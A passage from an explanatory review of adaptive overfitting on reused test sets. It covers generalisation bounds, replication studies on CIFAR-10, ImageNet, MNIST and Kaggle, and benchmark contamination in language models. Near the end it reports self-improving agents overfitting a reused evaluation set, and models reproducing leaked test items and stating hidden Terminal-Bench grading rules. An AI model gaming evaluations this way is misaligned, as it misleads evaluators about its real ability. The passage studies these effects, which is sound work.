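The bound for a recipe covers only the model that the reproducer trains. The explorer's original model may depend on the test set in ways that the recipe leaves out. Matching test scores do not extend the bound to the original, because two models with the same test error can have different true errors. Likewise, the ImageNet bounds apply to the network the referee would train, not to the published weights.

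The simplest solution is to use the reproduced model. A developer who needs the original can estimate how often the two models disagree on new, unlabelled examples, just as a host could compare submissions with a reference model. If the reproduced model has a true error of at most 10% and the two models disagree on 3% of new examples, the original's true error is at most 13%.

### A decoder that may know the test set

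The proof fails if the decoder contains information about the test set. In the extreme case, a decoder that contains the test labels could turn a one-bit message into a model with no test errors but a high true error.

Language models have memorised some public data sets. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) distinguishes memorising a data set from knowing facts about it, such as its column names. Memorising it means knowing more about its examples than anyone could learn by sampling from the same distribution. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 memorised many popular tables word for word.

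*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a direct test in which the experimenters removed every example of one class, showed a language model the rest and asked it to label the removed examples. Conventional methods scored zero because they had never seen that label. The language model recovered the labels almost perfectly on two standard data sets, one on breast cancer and one on irises.

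Bertran, Roth and Wu give two reasons to doubt that memorisation explains their results. The explorer needed many attempts to reach its best model, and reproductions got worse when the recipes were very short. This is good evidence that the decoder isn't simply recalling the answers, but the test set can also influence a language model through published advice about which methods work.

One of the CIFAR-10 recipes, for example, specifies a "VGG-style CNN with BatchNorm". Both techniques are newer than CIFAR-10, and researchers have had years to find out what scores well on its test images. Arora and Zhang's referee would need the definitions that Claude can do without.

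The small differences between the test set and the check set do not rule out this influence. For CIFAR-10, the experimenters made both sets by randomly splitting the published test images, so methods tuned to those images over the years would have the same advantage on both sets. Gene-Expr is a cleaner case because its data are synthetic, and all four reproductions succeeded there. Data collected after the language model's training would remove the problem for other tasks.

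Akinwande and colleagues point out the same weakness in their bounds for CLIP. The bounds assume that CLIP's image encoder was not trained on the data used to choose the prompts. Outsiders cannot check this because CLIP's developers have not published the training data.

### Finding a short description

There is no general method for finding a model's shortest description, so someone has to look for one that is short enough. Failing to find one does not show that the model has overfitted. The deliberate-overfitting test produced six such false alarms.

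Some good models may have no short description. Suppose developers study their test errors and then collect a million new training images to fix those errors. The decoder cannot include these images, because the choice of images depends on the test set. The description would have to specify the images or how to collect similar ones. A model that depends on the exact images could work well on new data and still have a very long description.

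A benchmark host could require a recipe with every submission and publish only the score of a model retrained from it. With 50,000 test examples, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a margin of 5 points, each recipe could be at most about 22 tokens long. The host would also have to pay for every training run and use a decoder that contains no information about the test set.

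## How much overfitting reused test sets show in practice

Researchers can measure adaptive overfitting by scoring old models on examples that nobody has used before. If years of reuse have inflated the old scores, the models should do worse on the new examples, and the most heavily tuned models should lose the most. Several groups have measured this since 2018, and most found far less overfitting than the worst-case bounds allow.

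### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels. They then used both the old and new images to test models published over about a decade.

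Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed. The table gives the percent accuracy of some of the models and their ranks among all those tested.

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
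| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

### Telling a harder test set from an overfitted one

For a single model, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from overfitting and how much from harder images. Recht and colleagues therefore compared models of different ages. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so if tuning had inflated the scores, progress on the old images should have brought less and less progress on the new ones. Instead they found these straight-line relationships, in percent:

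CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A nearly perfect classifier may lose little accuracy on a slightly harder test set, even if it has overfitted somewhat. But Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution, and a classifier with skill s gets it right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for the majority vote. If the new images are harder on average but their difficulty varies equally, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier.

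The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. The old cuda-convnet lost 11.0 points of accuracy and the much newer PyramidNet lost 2.9, but on the transformed scale both drops were 0.45. On ImageNet, AlexNet dropped by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. That difference is not much larger than sampling error, though a little overfitting is still possible.

Recht and colleagues also found direct evidence that the choice of images matters. They recorded each ImageNet candidate's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that the photograph showed its class, and built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool. Compared with the old images, the same models' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set designed to match the old selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on a set with a minimum frequency of 70%, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often.

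*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matched set was still harder than intended. Recht and colleagues had estimated selection frequencies from about ten workers per image. The Flickr pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet, so a Flickr image that eight of ten workers accepted was more likely to have got its score by luck than an ImageNet image with the same score. With 40 new workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. That remainder could come from overfitting or from other differences between the images.

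Comparing models of different ages cannot detect overfitting that affects them all equally. Recht and colleagues note that reusing a test set at all might inflate every model's test score by about the same amount. To check for that, researchers would need new examples from exactly the same distribution as the original test set.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST comes close to providing unused test data from the original collection. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the original image processing by trial and error, checking their results against the surviving training digits, and used it to regenerate the lost digits. Reconstruction barely changed the error rate of a LeNet5 network, which was 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on reconstructions of the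 same digits.

The table gives error rates in percent for classifiers trained on the official training set.

| Classifier | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
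| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every classifier had a slightly higher error rate on the recovered digits, and only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped ranks. For LeNet5 the increase is about 2.6 standard deviations, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it if the digits are independent. Yadav and Bottou attribute the increase to repeated use of the test set.

But part of the increase in error may have another cause. Nearest neighbours has essentially one setting to tune, the number of neighbours, and its error rate rose about as much as LeNet5's. Nearly half of the official test digits came from 48 writers, all Census Bureau employees with neat handwriting, so the official set may be a little easier. Either way, 25 years of reuse added at most 0.41 points of error for the classifiers in the table.

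Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to comparing classifiers on the same examples. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the confidence interval for the first classifier's error rate is already 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second's 1.7%. These calculations show why rankings can stay reliable longer than error rates, although they use the union bound and assume the comparisons were fixed in advance, so they do not cover adaptive reuse.

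### One hundred and twenty Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's competitions avoid the problem of collecting matching data years later, because Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which determines the scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Unless the split is faulty, the two parts come from the same distribution, so a systematic difference between the scores suggests overfitting.

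They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 29 of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and it was as often negative as positive. The largest competition, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. For those numbers, the tree bound allows a gap of 94 points, and a majority vote of random guesses could have produced a gap of about 8. But private scores followed public ones closely, even among the top 10% of submissions.

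Five competitions had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a flaw in each. In the worst case, the organisers had not split the test set at random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had too few examples, with 90 public examples in one, 209 private examples in another and 100 private examples in the third. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

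A finer test did find traces of overfitting. It measured, for each submission, how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Without overfitting, about 5% of submissions should have a gap so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, more submissions than that did. Such gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first attempts, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. But the gaps were about 1 percentage point at most, and with test sets this large even tiny differences are statistically significant. Many submissions also resemble one another, so their gaps are not independent evidence.

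Kaggle entrants have a reason to distrust small gains in their public score, because they know that a private score will decide the prize. Researchers who publish results on a public benchmark usually face no second test. Roelofs and colleagues also left out regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

These studies observed what researchers had already done. In October 2026, Matteo Fregonara, Tom Viering and Jan van Gemert published a controlled experiment, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They tested eight kinds of model on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs for each kind of model on each benchmark. In every run, they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets and trained a model with each of 30 random combinations of settings, for a total of 36,000 models. They then compared the test accuracy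 of the model that did best on the validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set.

If the validation and test sets are equally large, the two selected models are equally good on average, so the average difference between their test scores is the inflation caused by selecting on the test set. The table shows the range of this inflation over the eight kinds of model, in percentage points. RTE, MRPC and CoLA are language tasks, and MNIST-1D is a small artificial dataset related to MNIST. The last two columns show how the ranking by average score differs from the ranking under validation tuning. The first gives the number of models that overtook a rival when that model alone was tuned on the test set, and the second gives the number of pairs that changed places when all the models were.

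| Benchmark | Examples before splitting | Inflation | Overtook a rival (of 8) | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |

Inflation was generally larger where there was less data. In 35 of the 40 cases it was smaller than the variation between runs, but it was always in the same direction. Comparing a test-tuned model with validation-tuned rivals is therefore unfair, and 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival in such comparisons. When every model was tuned on the test set, the best model on each benchmark stayed the same, and only two pairs of models changed places, both nearly tied. The paper also cites 2026 work in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of drug-property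 leaderboards.

The experiment covers only a mild form of reuse. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert drew all 30 combinations before seeing any score, so the union bound for 30 models fixed in advance applies. They point out that a search that uses earlier scores to choose later combinations could overfit more.

Other recent papers have measured overfitting in searches of that kind. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared several methods for choosing models and settings over 200 steps. Results were consistently somewhat better on the validation data that guided the search than on separate test data, but the difference was similar for most methods and would not have changed the main conclusions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), by Lennart Schneider, Bernd Bischl and Matthias Feurer, reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs.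 According to the summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, overfitting was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the tuned settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

Automated agents can overfit even more. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* tested agents that repeatedly change themselves and keep the changes that score well on a reused evaluation set. Two of the existing methods it tested for selecting changes overfitted to that set by a wide margin. Even with 10,000 evaluation examples, one existing method accepted 71 changes that brought no true improvement.

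### Similarity between models

Several reasons have been proposed for why ordinary reuse does so little harm. One is that researchers react only to clear records, as under the Ladder. Another is that successful methods have short descriptions. A third is that the models make mostly the same mistakes. If two models misclassify almost the same photographs, a test set that is misleading about one is usually misleading about the other, so the second model adds little to the chance that some score is badly wrong. The ordinary union bound does not account for this overlap, because it adds the two chances in full.

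Horia Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For each pair, they calculated the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. The average was 85%, compared with 62% for models of the same accuracy that make unrelated mistakes. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Their theorem replaces most of the count of models with a count of reference models. Fix a level of agreement η, and let N be the smallest number of reference models such that each of the k models agrees in this sense, on at least a share η of the population, with one reference that is no more accurate than it and one that is no less accurate. If the k models are fixed in advance and η is not too close to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every generalisation gap is at most the larger of

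√(2 · ln(4N/δ) / n) and √(32 · (1 − η) · ln(4k/δ) / n)

The full number of models, k, now appears only in a term that shrinks as the agreement rises. But the constants are large, so the factor 32(1 − η) falls below the 1/2 in Hoeffding's formula only when η is above 98.4%. Mania and colleagues therefore used more exact numerical calculations for ImageNet. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75.6%, the ordinary union bound covers 257,397 models to within 1 point, and an agreement of 85% raises this number about fourfold. For a given number of models, the same gain narrows the interval by only about 5%, because the interval depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

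If Mania and colleagues also assume that every model gets the easy images right and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million. Real ImageNet models are not quite independent in this way, because their mistakes on the hard images are related too, but Mania and colleagues expect that to help.

For adaptive reuse, the theorem can be applied to the tree of possible choices. If a few reference models cover the whole tree at a high enough level of agreement, the bound on the gap grows with, for example, the fourth root of k, the number of scores, instead of the square root. This condition is very strict when k is large. For 10,000 scores on 50,000 images, every model in the tree would have to agree with its references on all but about one in 10^14 examples, and the bound would still be about 29 points. The high similarity of published models makes mild overfitting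 plausible, but it does not show that the condition holds.

### Many classes

A second candidate is the number of classes. Feldman and colleagues proved that an analyst who knows nothing about the labels of an m-class problem, and receives k exact scores on n test examples, can raise test accuracy above the chance level of 1/m by at most a constant times the larger of

√(k · log n / (mn)) and k · log n / n

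The test accuracy of random guessing varies less when there are more classes. With m classes and n test examples, its standard deviation is √((1/m)(1 − 1/m)/n). For n = 10,000 this is 0.5 points with two classes, 0.3 with ten and 0.03 with 1,000. The tree argument then gives the √(k · log n / (mn)) term. The k · log n / n term covers larger deviations, because a count with a low average, such as the number of correct guesses with 1,000 classes, is more likely to be far above that average than it would be under a normal distribution.

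The square-root term is the larger one until k, the number of scores, reaches about n/(m · log n), which is roughly 100 for CIFAR-10 but only five for ImageNet. Up to that point, an analyst needs five times as many scores to gain the same advantage with ten classes as with two. After it, extra classes no longer tighten the bound. The theorem also assumes that the analyst starts with no information about the labels, so it does not cover the ImageNet attack described earlier, which used an existing model to narrow down the possible labels.

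The Kaggle results suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 120 competitions, 40 were scored by AUC, which is normally used for two-class problems, and Roelofs and colleagues found similar results in those 40 and in the others.

### Analysts with limited memory

Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2019 that the guarantees for adaptive reuse are pessimistic because they allow for an analyst with perfect recall. Their "natural analysts" have human biases, such as giving more weight to recent results. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes the result as a range of cases between models fixed in advance and a fully adversarial analyst. The majority vote of lucky guesses lies near the adversarial end because it weights the first score as heavily as the thousandth. A research agent that keeps a complete log may not have these human limits.

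### Why mild results are not a guarantee

Recht and colleagues suggest that standard practice can reach only a limited set of models, perhaps few enough for uniform convergence to hold over that set. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the finite-class formula allows about 10^107 models for a margin of 5 points and about 550 for a margin of 1 point. The number of models that ImageNet researchers might have built could well be below 10^107.

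A small measured gap is consistent with the models having come from a small class, but this remains a guess about the past because nobody listed the class before using the test set. The gap does not identify the class, so we cannot use it to derive a bound for the next competition. It also does not make the VC bound useful, because that bound is vacuous for large networks whether or not anyone overfits.

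The measurements showing little overfitting also come mostly from large test sets with a single overall score, used by people who were trying to build good models. Allouah and Duchi point out that the ImageNet results do not show that a test set can be reused reliably when developers draw on many task-specific comparisons.

### Test examples in the training data

The replication studies also assumed that the models had not been trained on the test examples. That assumption was reasonable for ImageNet classifiers trained on a fixed set of images, but it is much less safe for language models. Contamination is a problem even without reuse, because a model that has memorised the answers gets a misleading score the first time anyone tests it.

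*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions, for memorised test examples. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set. The experimenters counted an example as leaked only if the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched, ignoring spacing and capitalisation. In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the next four programming problems in order, including a spelling mistake in the original.

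They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked example as wrong. HumanEval consists of programming problems and OpenBookQA of science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Leaked examples marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
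| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first place to last. The recalculated score is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But the strict matching rule also misses examples that a model remembers only partly or in different wording. The true ranking is therefore uncertain, but the original can't be trusted. In the replication studies, by contrast, the order of the models was the most reliable part of the old results.

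Models can also pick up test material in later stages of training. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents with hidden grading tests, the experimenters checked whether models stated grading rules that nobody had given them. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to do so while working on 9 of the 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 on 1. One task was to write a harmonisation in the style of Bach, and its instructions didn't mention vocal ranges. When the experimenters asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check.
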